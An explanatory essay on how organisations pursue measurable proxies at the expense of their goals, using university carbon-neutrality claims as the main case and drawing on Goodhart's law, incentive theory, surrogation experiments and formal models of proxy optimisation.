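# When organisations pursue a measurable target and neglect the goal behind it: carbon neutrality and proxy optimisation

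## Goals, proxies and what "carbon neutral" counts

An organisation that cannot measure its goal usually sets a target for something related that it can measure, which economists call a proxy. For example, a school that wants educated pupils counts examination passes, and a central bank that wants low inflation watches the money supply. Problems arise when people find ways to improve the proxy without advancing the goal. Carbon neutrality is a well-documented case. A company or university that wants to reduce global warming cannot measure its own effect on the climate, so it aims for net emissions of zero, calculated as its greenhouse gas emissions minus the reductions it has paid for elsewhere.

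In April 2026 the University at Buffalo, a public university in New York State, announced that it had become carbon neutral for the emissions it directly controls. According to its announcement, *On Earth Day, UB announces major milestone in carbon neutrality goal* (2026), it had cut those emissions by 66% since 2007 and bought 42,100 carbon credits, each representing a tonne of carbon dioxide (or the equivalent in other gases) avoided or removed somewhere else. Older line-by-line figures appear in AASHE's *OP-2* (2022), the university's self-reported, unaudited filing for the campus ratings of the Association for the Advancement of Sustainability in Higher Education. Between the academic years 2008–09 and 2018–19, the university's counted emissions fell by 62%. Counted emissions from purchased electricity fell from 79,113 tonnes to 623 because the university bought renewable energy certificates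 to cover all of that electricity. That drop was larger than the fall in the total, because all other emissions combined rose. Emissions from boilers and other fixed burners went from 28,978 tonnes to 32,826.

The University at Buffalo has since built large solar arrays, converted several buildings and secured more than $80 million for further work, so its boilers may well burn less gas today than in 2019. By its own count, gas heating, refrigerants and the vehicle fleet still made up 36% of its 2025 emissions inventory. The university published all of these figures, and nobody need have acted in bad faith for its reported net emissions to reach zero while it still burned gas. In Carleton College's *Going Greener*, the environmental scientist Alex Barron mentions a starker case, a carbon-neutral institution whose direct emissions had grown by more than half.

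### Goal, proxy, target

The goal is the outcome an organisation wants, in this case less global warming, whether or not anyone can measure it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. A target is a value of the proxy that somebody asks people to reach, or pays or praises them for reaching. At Buffalo, the proxy was direct emissions minus credits, and the target was zero by 2030. A proxy can do little harm for years while people only monitor it, but once it becomes a target, somebody has a reason to change it.

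The pattern described in this section is usually called Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, though most people quote it in words he did not write. In the early 1970s central banks adopted money supply targets to control inflation, and each bank picked the measure of money that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" as soon as "pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He has since called this a "humorous, throwaway line" with some limited observation behind it but no deeper analysis.

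The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion in the same decade while studying social programmes. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) says he arguably got there first. Campbell held that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". The popular version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about audits of British universities, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and had degree classes in mind. Once everybody expects students to get an upper second, people can no longer use the grade to tell students apart.

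These are different claims. Goodhart described a correlation that fails when it is used for control, which can happen without cheating because people respond to the control. Campbell described pressure on people, and added that the work itself deteriorates along with the number. Strathern's sentence drops both the statistics and the words "tend to", and taken literally it is too strong. A gas meter remains a good measure of gas burned even when bonuses depend on the reading, provided nobody can tamper with the meter. How far a target corrupts its measure depends on how easily someone can change the number without changing what it is meant to measure. That is hard with a gas meter, but an organisation can lower its net emissions figure by buying offsets.

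### How an organisation builds a carbon account

Most carbon accounts follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a family of standards that the World Resources Institute and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development launched in 1998. The Science Based Targets initiative, a private body, has now validated the emission targets of more than 10,000 companies, and each had to draw up an emissions inventory by the Protocol's rules first, according to GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026).

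The rules sort emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 covers an organisation's own sources, such as boilers, vehicles and leaking refrigerants. Scope 2 covers the energy it buys, mainly electricity. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, including commuting, flights, waste and purchased goods. At Duke University in North Carolina, the three scopes made up 30%, 34% and roughly 36% of emissions in 2024, according to the university's *Duke Reaches Important Milestone in Carbon Neutrality* (2024). The same tonne can correctly be counted in several organisations' accounts, because a power station's Scope 1 emissions are also its customers' Scope 2 emissions.

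An organisation must first draw a boundary around the emissions it counts as its own. This is easy for a firm that owns everything it runs. For joint ventures, the 2004 edition of the standard, which WBCSD co-published, lets a company count either emissions in proportion to its ownership share, or all emissions from operations it controls and none from the others. Suppose a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year, one company owns 40% of it, and a partner owns the rest and runs it. The first company counts 40,000 tonnes if it reports by ownership share and none if it reports by control. If it reports by control while the partner reports by share, 40,000 tonnes appear in neither account. If they choose the other way round, the two accounts add up to 140,000 tonnes. The standard recommends neither method for voluntary reports, though it encourages companies to work out both.

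Measuring progress also requires a base year, and the result can depend heavily on which years are compared. At Duke, the pandemic cut commuting emissions by 85% and air travel emissions by 98% between 2019 and 2021. Comparing 2021 with a 2019 base year would have made the university's travel policy look very successful, but air travel has since returned to its pre-pandemic level.

The rules allow two ways of calculating emissions from electricity. The location-based method multiplies the power used by the average emissions of the local grid. The market-based method is based on what the organisation has contracted for, including renewable energy certificates. A certificate proves that someone generated a unit of electricity from a source such as wind or sun, and its owner may count the same amount of its own consumption as clean. An organisation can buy certificates unbundled, meaning separately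 from the electricity itself.

Carbon credits enter last, and strictly speaking they lie outside the inventory. A company must state its Scope 1 and 2 total independently of any trades in emissions, as Exponential Roadmap Initiative's *Key requirements of the GHG Protocol Corporate Standard* (2025) summarises the rule. "Carbon neutral" is therefore a claim that the organisation adds on top of its account. The subtraction is simple:

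net emissions = (Scope 1 + Scope 2 + Scope 3, as far as the boundary includes them) − credits retired

An organisation is carbon neutral when its emissions minus the carbon credits it has retired equal zero, over a stated period and within a stated boundary. Retiring a credit means cancelling it so that nobody can use it again.

Colorado State University's *FY25 GHG Inventory Report* shows how the parts fit together. The university rounds its figures, so they do not add up exactly.

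| Line | Scope | Tonnes of CO₂ equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 1 | 48,700 |
| Agriculture, vehicles, refrigerants | 1 | 13,100 |
| Electricity | 2 | 61,100 |
| Commuting, flights, waste | 3 | 21,300 |
| Other fuel- and energy-related activities | 3 | 22,100 |
| Credits | – | −700 |
| Total | | 165,500 |

On these figures, the university could call itself neutral by retiring another 165,500 credits. Alternatively, it could limit the claim to Scopes 1 and 2, which would exclude some 43,500 tonnes, and use certificates for its electricity to remove up to 61,100 more. It would then need only about 62,000 credits, and the campus would burn as much gas as before. This is a hypothetical calculation from Colorado State's published numbers, but Buffalo took each of these steps.

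Buffalo leaves out Scope 3 emissions because its estimates rest on surveys and assumptions, which makes them less certain, and because covering those emissions would cost more. The first reason is fair, since a university can't buy the right number of credits for a quantity it doesn't know. But the carbon neutrality claim still excludes roughly half of the university's own inventory.

These rules will stay in place for some time. GHG Protocol says a new joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization is due in the last quarter of 2028, after a public consultation in 2027. One aim of the revision is to give companies a structured place to report credits and similar purchases separately from the inventory.

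### Carbon neutral is weaker than net zero

Organisations often use "carbon neutral" and "net zero" interchangeably. Buffalo's president said that the university's energy and fuel "now have a net-zero greenhouse gas impact on the climate". In the stricter usage, net zero means making deep cuts first and balancing only the remainder by removing carbon dioxide from the air, usually by a date decades ahead. *Science-based targets miss the mark* (Reisinger, Cowie and colleagues, 2024) describes the rules of the Science Based Targets initiative, which requires a set annual rate of reduction, bars offsets in the near term, and lets a company balance what is left only with removals that the initiative regards as permanent. Buffalo would not meet these rules, because a third of its direct emissions remained and its credits came from destroying old refrigerant-type gases that might otherwise have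 leaked, which prevents emissions but removes nothing from the air.

The phrase has a third meaning at the global scale, and Reisinger and colleagues find considerable confusion about it. To hold warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, global carbon dioxide emissions have to reach net zero around the early 2050s. Even in the most ambitious scenarios, total greenhouse gas emissions do not reach net zero before about 2070, and in some they never do. Nearly all of those scenarios temporarily exceed 1.5°C, so after reaching net zero, the world would have to remove more carbon dioxide than it emits for a long time.

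### From less warming to a bought zero

Several steps separate the thing wanted from the number reported:

less warming → lower cumulative global emissions → emissions the organisation causes to change → emissions it counts → counted emissions minus credits

The step from warming to cumulative emissions is physics, and for carbon dioxide it loses little. Much of the gas stays in the air for centuries, so warming follows the running total, roughly in proportion:

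warming ≈ k × (emissions in year 1 + emissions in year 2 + … + emissions this year)

where k is a constant that climate scientists estimate. Methane does not fit the formula, because it breaks down within decades, and a carbon account that converts methane into "equivalent" carbon dioxide blurs the difference.

The timing of cuts matters because warming depends on total emissions over time. Suppose two companies each emit 100,000 tonnes in 2025 and promise to reach zero in 2050. One cuts steadily every year and adds 1.25 million tonnes to the total. The other changes nothing until the final year and adds about 2.5 million, doing twice the damage even though both meet the target. Buffalo's climate scientists use the same fact to defend carbon credits. "The climate system responds to cumulative emissions, not intentions," they write, and since new heating for 13 million square feet of buildings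 will take years, they argue that the university should pay for cuts elsewhere in the meantime. This is a good argument if each credit represents a real tonne and buying credits does not slow the building work, but neither condition is safe to assume.

Moving from the global total to the change that one organisation causes loses more of the original goal. A global total does not specify who should cut how much. Many companies set their targets at the average rate of reduction in global scenarios, and Reisinger and colleagues object that rich and capable firms that only match the average leave a gap that poorer ones cannot fill. Almost 90% of the companies with targets aligned to 1.5°C are in advanced economies, and fewer than 1% are in Africa. An organisation also influences emissions well beyond its own operations. What a university teaches, or what a manufacturer sells, may change emissions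 far more than its heating does. Nobody can observe the change an organisation causes directly, because it is the difference between the world as it is and the world as it would have been otherwise.

An inventory allocates emissions that have already happened, without comparing them with what would have happened otherwise. Methods that make this comparison are called consequential accounting. ESG Today's *GHG Protocol Releases Draft Update to Framework for Reporting Scope 2 Emissions* describes them as estimates of the system-wide effects of actions such as buying clean power. The Protocol's governors want to keep these estimates separate from the inventory so that inventories stay comparable, which is sensible for accountants but awkward for anyone who wants to know whether an action helped. A railway that wins freight from lorries can raise its own count while lowering global emissions.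 A factory that closes a dirty workshop and buys the same parts from a supplier lowers its Scope 1 and 2 count but may not reduce global emissions.

The final step subtracts credits from counted emissions, and the result can stop reflecting the goal altogether. Net emissions are zero whenever credits equal counted emissions, whether both are 1,000 tonnes or both are a million, so a net figure of zero doesn't show how much the organisation emits. The subtraction also treats credits as if they were measured the way fuel use is. The fuel part of the count comes largely from meters and bills, whereas a credit rests on an estimate of what somebody else would have done without the money.

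### Why zero, and what happens after it

Zero is still an attractive target, for respectable reasons. A promise to cut emissions by 40% raises questions about the baseline year, how the cut compares with other organisations' cuts, and why it isn't 50%. A promise of zero seems to answer these in advance, and a university president can state it in one sentence and sign it in public. In June 2007, 284 American university presidents signed such a pledge, and by 2010 the number was nearly 700. Zero also has a definite point of completion that an organisation can announce. Buffalo's president did so on Earth Day, saying the target had been met five years early.

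A target of zero net emissions changes how much each tonne matters to an organisation. Just short of zero, the remaining tonnes decide whether it meets the target, and buying credits is the quickest way to cover them. After zero, cutting another tonne on campus adds nothing to the claim and only saves the price of one credit. The Duke Chronicle (2025) reported that Duke reduced its emissions by 31% over 17 years and covered the remainder with $4 million of offsets. The university retired 232,000 credits, so it paid about $17 a tonne. If the claim were the only motive, no cut that cost more than that would be worth making. Duke had other motives, including energy savings that it expected to repay its investments over time, and it continued building a more efficient heating system after the announcement.

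Neutral status also lapses every year, so the university has to count its emissions again and retire fresh credits, as The Duke Chronicle's *Duke met its 2024 carbon neutrality goal. What happens next?* (2025) pointed out three months after the celebration. By February 2025 the university's climate staff were suggesting that neutrality might not be the most effective strategy. Duke bought enough credits to stay neutral for one more year while it worked on a new goal that "prioritizes direct emissions reductions", as Duke University's *Towards a New Carbon Goal* puts it. The College Fix, a conservative campus news site that drew on the student paper's reporting, wrote that Duke would then stop spending $4 million a year on offsets and aim for net zero in 25 years.

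The staff may have met the target, seen what it measured, and looked for a better one. That is at least as plausible as the cynical reading, that the pledge lasted only about as long as the publicity. The new goal deals with the boilers, which the old one allowed them to leave alone. But 25 years is a long time when the total grows every year, and much will depend on the interim targets.

### Four ways a proxy fails

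Saying that a proxy diverged from its goal doesn't explain how it happened. Manheim and Garrabrant, who had both public policy and machine learning in mind, identify four mechanisms. In their set-up, a regulator cares about a goal G but can see only a metric M, and so accepts whatever scores above some threshold on M.

In regressional failure, the metric is the goal plus noise, M = G + error. Selecting for high M therefore selects for large errors as well as high G, and this happens with any imprecise metric. If the errors average zero and vary as much as the goal does, and both follow the bell curve, then on average half of the amount by which a score exceeds the mean is error. A company that picks the suppliers with the lowest estimated emissions will pick some only because their estimates are too low.

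Extremal failure happens when a metric is pushed beyond the range in which anyone has checked it, and its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. A few firms buying carbon credits can all choose from the best projects, but when thousands buy at once, the money reaches kinds of project nobody has examined.

Causal failure happens when the regulator acts on the metric, or on something between it and the goal, and so breaks the connection that made the metric useful. Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest example is a teacher who raises pupils' grades by altering them. The number of certificates used to rise because people built wind farms, but a university that buys certificates from an old wind farm increases its own total without causing anyone to build a new one.

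Adversarial failure requires a second party that has its own aims and knows what the regulator looks at. In the standard story, which may be a legend, the British in India paid for dead cobras, so locals bred them. Reisinger and colleagues warn that some methane emitters have an incentive to adopt a newer way of weighting the gas, because they could then claim "climate neutrality" while their methane emissions stay high.

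The four often occur together and can be hard to tell apart in practice, but it is worth trying because they have different remedies. Better measurement reduces the noise in a supplier's estimate but does not stop a seller from exaggerating. Buffalo's electricity figure seems to be mainly a causal failure. The university measured its consumption well enough, but then changed the figure by a method that need not have affected any power station.

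### A proxy for a proxy

In *The dangerous obsession with net-zero*, the geographer Mike Hulme calls net zero a "double-proxy" because it stands in for global temperature, which is itself a crude proxy for the welfare of people and ecosystems. He traces the idea to the late 2000s, when climate scientists turned from comparing high and low emission paths to adding up cumulative emissions. This led to the idea of a carbon "budget" that the world could exhaust, and then to a single number that governments adopted between 2015 and 2018. Hulme objects that policymakers then pursue the number and forget why anyone worried about the climate. On this view, the chain above leaves out a step, because its first term, less warming, is itself a proxy for welfare.

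The best reply comes from people who share much of the complaint. Reisinger and colleagues call "net zero by 2050" an overly simplistic catchphrase, yet they grant that such numbers give governments and companies a focal point for common action, and that universal rules make it harder for individual emitters to argue that they are a special case. Human welfare has no agreed unit, so two hundred governments told to maximise it would each report success by their own standards, whereas a country that has promised net zero and is building coal plants has to explain how the two fit together.

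That reply works better for the world than for a university. Warming from carbon dioxide depends on the cumulative total emitted, so the temperature will keep rising until roughly when global net emissions of the gas reach zero. Hulme may be right that global net emissions leave out much of what people care about, but they are a close proxy for temperature, and the world as a whole can't buy credits from anyone else. An organisation that adopts the same target keeps the simplicity and the focal point, but it can also choose which emissions to count, buy certificates and subtract reductions made by others.

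## Why effort moves to what is measured

People in an organisation can end up pursuing the number instead of the goal for two separate reasons. One is incentives. They know that the number is not the goal, but it earns them pay, promotion or praise. The other is a mistake that accounting researchers call surrogation, in which people stop distinguishing the measure from the thing it measures. For example, a sustainability manager at one university might buy cheap certificates because a bonus depends on the net emissions figure, while a manager at another buys the same certificates and sincerely believes that the campus has stopped affecting the climate. Their accounts would look identical, but abolishing the bonus would change only the first manager's behaviour.

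### Rewarding A while hoping for B

The best-known account of the incentive problem is Kerr's *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (1995), an update of a 1975 article. Kerr, a management scholar, starts from a claim few people would dispute, that people find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, or pretend to, often at the expense of everything else. An organisation that rewards one kind of behaviour while hoping for another should therefore expect the kind it rewards.

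One of Kerr's cases is the health claims division of a large American insurance company, which wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Policyholders complained when they were underpaid but usually not when they were overpaid. Staff often could not tell from a doctor's statement which of two operations the patient had undergone, and writing to ask would have lowered the share of claims paid within two days, which the company also measured. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!" Because the complaint count missed most overpayments, staff shifted their errors towards paying too much.

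The same division gave annual rises of 5% to a few outstanding workers, 4% to nearly everyone else, and 3% to people whom many other companies might have dismissed, so hard work added only one percentage point. But anybody who was absent or late three times in six months lost the whole rise. Kerr reports that the company got good attendance, which the scheme rewarded most, rather than the performance it hoped for.

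Another case compares American soldiers in two wars. In the Second World War, a soldier went home when the war was won, so disobeying an order to take a hill could delay his own return. In Vietnam, he went home when his tour of duty ended, whatever the state of the war, and a mutineer was more likely to be sent for rest than punished. Kerr suggests that this difference in rewards helps explain why soldiers disobeyed much more in Vietnam. Kerr admits to some oversimplification, and the wars differed in so many other ways that the comparison can't show how much the rewards mattered.

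The 1995 version adds a case from Broward County, Florida, where courts paid psychiatrists $325 for finding an elderly or disabled person mentally incompetent and $125 for finding them competent. Of 598 proceedings that began and ended in 1993, 570 ended in a verdict of incapacity. Paying more for one finding is a bad way to pay an expert, but these figures don't show how much the fees affected the verdicts. Kerr gives no figures from a county that paid the same fee for either finding, and families may bring mostly clear cases to court.

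Kerr offers four explanations for why such systems are so common. Managers like simple, quantifiable standards, and they give too much weight to work that is easy to see. Sometimes the most effective reward is ruled out as unfair. Sending soldiers home only after a victory, for example, puts the whole burden on whoever happens to be serving. The fourth explanation is hypocrisy, since the person setting the reward may be getting the behaviour they wanted, whatever they say in public. This possibility is easy to overlook when judging a carbon target. If a company's directors mainly want good publicity, a cheap claim of neutrality serves their purpose, and redesigning the target won't help until they want something else.

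### When a mixed reward makes sense

Kerr's critics accept that people follow rewards but deny that a mismatch between rewards and hopes is always foolish. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) argues that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that no reward system can remove the contradiction. A police department's official goal is to fight crime, but much of its useful work resembles social work, so rewarding only crime-fighting would harm both the force and the public. Someone who reports to both a product manager and the head of a technical department will also face demands that nobody can fully reconcile.

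Their example of environmental clean-up in Eastern Europe is closer to carbon targets. During a period of great change, a government may have to support a highly polluting factory for a while to reach its long-term aims. The policy looks foolish at the time, and only a longer view can show whether it was wise. The University at Buffalo makes a similar argument for buying credits while it replaces its heating. But an organisation with no intention of changing could say the same thing, and it would look no different in the short term. An outsider needs dates and budgets for the long-term work to tell them apart.

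Boettger and Greer conclude that organisations should teach people to handle inconsistent demands. They object to Kerr's aim of building an organisation in which "no one needs goodness", because they think it is impossible to achieve and demeans the people in the organisation. Kerr grants that some soldiers will be patriotic and some employees will care about doing their jobs well without a reward, but regards an employer who benefits from this as a "fortunate bystander". Both sides therefore accept that unrewarded motivation exists, but disagree about whether an organisation can rely on it. The answer depends partly on what happens to that motivation when someone introduces a reward for something else.

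### A model with two tasks

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) use a model to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages even where their employers could measure output and pay for it. They argue that most jobs have several parts, and that rewarding one part draws attention away from the rest. Their example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to teach the basic skills that appear in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

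In the model, a worker chooses how much effort to put into each task, and the burden of that effort depends on all the tasks together. The employer sees only imperfect signals of effort and pays a wage that rises linearly with them. Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for people doing some work for its own sake. Single-task models could leave this out, because the effort a worker would make without a bonus did not affect the best contract. With several tasks it matters a great deal, because a bonus can displace that unpaid effort.

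A small version shows how this works. Suppose that a worker puts effort e₁ into a task that the employer measures and effort e₂ into one that it does not. The personal cost is

cost = ½(e₁² + e₂²) + k·e₁·e₂

where k lies between 0 and 1 and describes how much the two tasks get in each other's way. At k = 0 they don't interfere at all. The employer pays b for each unit of e₁, and the worker has an inner motive worth m for each unit of e₂. To keep things simple, this version leaves out measurement error and the worker's dislike of risk. The worker chooses both efforts to maximise

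b·e₁ + m·e₂ − cost

At the best choice, a little more of either effort would bring in exactly what it costs:

b = e₁ + k·e₂

m = e₂ + k·e₁

Solving this pair of equations gives

e₁ = (b − km)/(1 − k²)

e₂ = (m − kb)/(1 − k²)

The reward b has a minus sign in the formula for e₂, so raising it reduces effort on the unmeasured task. Effort on the measured task makes each unit of effort on the other one harder, so the worker does less of it, despite caring about it as much as before and not being paid to neglect it.

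Now suppose that the employer's goal is worth e₁ + w·e₂, so w is the value of a unit of unmeasured effort compared with a unit of measured effort. Raising b by one unit raises e₁ by 1/(1 − k²) and lowers e₂ by k/(1 − k²). The goal therefore changes by

(1 − wk)/(1 − k²)

which is negative exactly when w is greater than 1/k. With k = 0.5 the dividing line is w = 2. The table sets m = 1 and compares a case above the line with one below it.

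| Reward b | Measured effort e₁ | Unmeasured effort e₂ | Goal if w = 3 | Goal if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The same rewards produce the same efforts whether w is 3 or 1. As the reward rises, however, the goal falls by a third when w = 3 and doubles when w = 1. An employer who watches only e₁ sees the same success in both cases and cannot tell which value of w applies.

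The result holds only while both efforts stay above zero, which in this example means a reward between 0.5 and 2. Above 2, the worker has no unmeasured effort left to withdraw, so a bigger reward raises the goal's value again, and at b = 3 it is back to 3. But the worker's personal cost has risen from 0.5 to 4.5, so employer and worker together are much worse off than when they started.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula has the same turning point. In the notation of this example, its numerator is 1 − wk, so the best reward for the measured task is negative once w exceeds 1/k. Few employers would fine people for good test results, but the formula explains why an employer might sensibly offer no bonus even for work it can measure perfectly.

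They also prove a more extreme result, in which a homeowner hires a builder and can check whether the job finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. A job done with no courtesy or attention to detail is worth nothing. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so for a fixed fee the builder will divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, makes an hour spent on speed worth more to the builder than an hour spent on care, so all the hours go to speed. The best contract therefore contains no bonus. This result assumes that hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks. In the worked example they are not, and effort moves gradually.

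Some evidence from business fits the model. Research on the electronics industry, cited by Holmstrom and Milgrom, found that firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of otherwise very similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. The model predicts this difference, because a manager with a strong sales bonus and no stake in the restaurant's long-term value would neglect that value. But these comparisons are between arrangements that firms chose for themselves, possibly for other reasons.

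For a carbon target, k is likely to be high when the same few people and the same budget have to cover both the reported number and everything outside it, and w is high when the boundary leaves out most of what the organisation could do about emissions. Nobody has estimated either quantity for a real university, so the model can't be used to determine whether Buffalo's target did harm. It does give a reason to ask the staff what they would have worked on if the net figure had not been due.

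### Taking the measure for the goal

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, people choose deliberately where to put their effort. Surrogation, which means treating a measure as if it were the goal, requires neither calculation nor cheating. For example, a firm that wants satisfied customers may track the score on a satisfaction survey, and its managers may come to make decisions as though the score were the satisfaction.

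Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, gave surrogation its name and tested how pay affects it. They expected managers to surrogate because people faced with a hard question, such as "Is our strategy working?", tend to answer an easier one, such as "Has the score gone up?" In two experiments, they compared people paid on a single measure of a strategic aim with people paid on several. Surrogation was more common with the single measure. A plausible reason is that multiple measures of the same aim sometimes disagree, which reminds people that none of them is the aim itself.

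In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), the same three researchers found that managers who helped choose the strategy surrogated less. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy without choosing it did not have the same effect. If this holds in real organisations, consultation on a climate plan may do little to keep its purpose in people's minds, however thorough the discussion. A manager who chose to reduce emissions might better remember the purpose of a number they were later given to track.

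Experiments with bonuses have a weakness as evidence of a mental mistake, because someone whose pay depends on a measure has a good reason to pursue it without being confused about anything. In *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, Akinyele (2019) had 80 online workers play managers, randomly assigned them to fixed or performance pay, and described their imaginary company's culture as either controlling or flexible. Performance pay led to significantly more surrogation. But Akinyele expected this partly because people on performance pay have little or no incentive to look beyond the measure, which is also Kerr's explanation. The company's culture made no detectable difference, though with only about 20 people in each of the four groups and a culture that existed only in a written scenario, that is weak evidence about real workplaces.

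Better evidence for a separate mental cause comes from people with no bonus at stake. *Surrogation*, a seminar paper, reports that the mere presence of a measure was enough to make managers surrogate, or treat the measure as the objective, even when their pay didn't depend on it. It also reports support for the idea that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the two apart. *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives* similarly reports that greater brain activity and longer response times went together with less surrogation. The researchers take this as a sign that thinking harder can reduce the mistake, but the correlation could also arise because careful people are both slower and less prone to it.

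This finding matters for voluntary carbon targets because often nobody's salary depends on them. On this evidence, staff could come to treat the number as the goal simply because it appears in every annual report, so attaching no money to it may not prevent the problem. The Buffalo president's remark about a net-zero impact on the climate presented the result of a subtraction as a fact about the atmosphere, though one sentence can't show what the speaker believes.

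*Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), by Kelly Wang, Mandy Cheng and Linda Chang, reports another experiment, which compared fixed measurement systems with flexible ones, in which managers may adapt the measures as circumstances change. Flexibility reduced surrogation when the business environment was changing quickly and when choosing one investment meant giving up another. The researchers explain in UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making* that managers who have to ask whether a measure is still appropriate are more likely to remember that it is only a measure. They mention a mining company that receives a high sustainability rating and believes its strategy has worked, although it has brought no lasting benefit to local communities.

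Freedom to change the measures affects the two causes in opposite ways. It keeps honest managers thinking about the goal, but lets managers who are chasing a bonus pick measures that make them look good. Carbon accounting already offers plenty of choice over boundaries, base years and methods. An organisation needs some idea of which problem it has before it gives people more choice.

### Ambulances and bank accounts

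Both causes are easier to recognise in a familiar setting, such as an ambulance service. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. In a 2006 study of targets in the English health service, Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood described how some services recorded many responses just under eight minutes and far fewer just over. Traffic and distance do not produce that pattern, which suggests that somebody had adjusted the records. The target also covered only the calls that a service classed as life-threatening, and services differed widely in how many calls they classed that way. Many ambulances may have arrived sooner, but nobody could tell how many from the recorded times alone.

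Like a carbon target of zero, the eight-minute response target had a single threshold. Such a target concentrates attention on the cases closest to the threshold, whether or not effort does the most good there. A response time of eight minutes and ten seconds counted as a failure, so there was a strong temptation to take ten seconds off it. Cutting a twenty-minute response to twelve might have mattered far more to the patient, but it earned nothing because both times counted as failures.

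The American bank Wells Fargo wanted to sell more products to its existing customers, a strategy known as cross-selling, and tracked the number of accounts per customer. This led to 3.5 million unauthorised accounts, according to UNSW BusinessThink. The bank's own investigation, quoted in CUSO Magazine's *The Monster Lurking in Your Data* (2021), blamed "the distortion of the Community Bank's sales culture and performance management system". This distortion, together with aggressive sales management, had pressured employees to sell products that customers did not want or need, and in some cases to open accounts without permission.

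Writers on surrogation, including UNSW BusinessThink, often use Wells Fargo as their main example. That seems wrong for the employees who opened the accounts. They can't have thought customers wanted accounts they hadn't been told about, and the bank's report describes people under pressure, which is a problem of incentives. Surrogation better explains the behaviour of managers further up, who may have seen the number of accounts per customer rise and concluded that customers were becoming more loyal. Employees could have treated the number as a tool while managers took it as fact. A carbon account passes through a similar chain, from the staff who buy the credits to the president who announces the result.

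### What exactly goes wrong

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the broader term "value capture" for what happens when simple metrics replace complex values. He objects that the metrics distort the values they replace. Someone who starts counting steps to be healthy may end up caring about the step count itself. Unlike surrogation, which is a mistake about what a number represents, value capture changes what the person is trying to achieve. That person might know that steps are only part of health and still go for another walk when they need sleep.

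In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth agrees that something goes wrong in such cases but thinks Nguyen's account leaves open what it is. A proxy by definition leaves out part of what people value, so it is bound to distort. It may still be useful, because people often have to make decisions about things too complicated to measure in full. Neth therefore asks the narrower question of when maximising a proxy makes things worse.

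Neth uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell built in 2020 to study artificial intelligence. In the model, the world has several features, each with a minimum level. True value depends on all of the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point having more of one feature means having less of another. Maximising the proxy drives every feature it leaves out to its minimum. If one of those features were still above its minimum, reducing it slightly would free resources for a feature that the proxy counts, which would raise the score.

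Whether maximising a proxy is disastrous depends on the starting point. In one of Neth's examples, true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, neither can fall below zero, and resources limit them to combinations where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Only happiness is measurable, so the proxy is x. Maximising it leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, with a true value of about 4.25. A world that started with 3 of each drops from 6 to about 4.25, a heavy loss. A world that started with 2 of each rises from 4 to about 4.25, so it is slightly better off even though it has no beauty left.

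Neth's main disagreement is with Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proposed a general condition under which optimising a proxy becomes harmful. Roughly, it must be impossible to keep reducing one feature for ever and make up for the loss with others. Neth objects that the condition doesn't guarantee any harm in practice, because a feature may reach its minimum before much damage has occurred, as beauty does in the second world. The condition also excludes every scale of value that has a worst possible point, although proxies can fail on those scales too.

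Neth replaces it with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature that the proxy ignores is currently above its minimum and any achievable world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave things worse than they are now. Neth's example is a university department that counts publications. Publishing slightly less significant papers is probably acceptable if the department publishes many more of them, but no number of worthless papers would make up for losing significance altogether.

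The condition is a good test because someone judging a target can apply it without measuring the goal exactly. They need only list what the number leaves out and ask whether losing any of it completely would be worse than carrying on as before. Neth also defines two ways of measuring the damage. One compares the result of maximising the proxy with the status quo, and in the example it gives a loss of 1.75 for the first world and a gain of 0.25 for the second. The other compares the result with the best achievable outcome, where x and y are both about 3.32, and gives a loss of about 2.4 for either world. This second loss is the most that it would be worth giving up, in the same units, to find out what one really values and pursue that directly.

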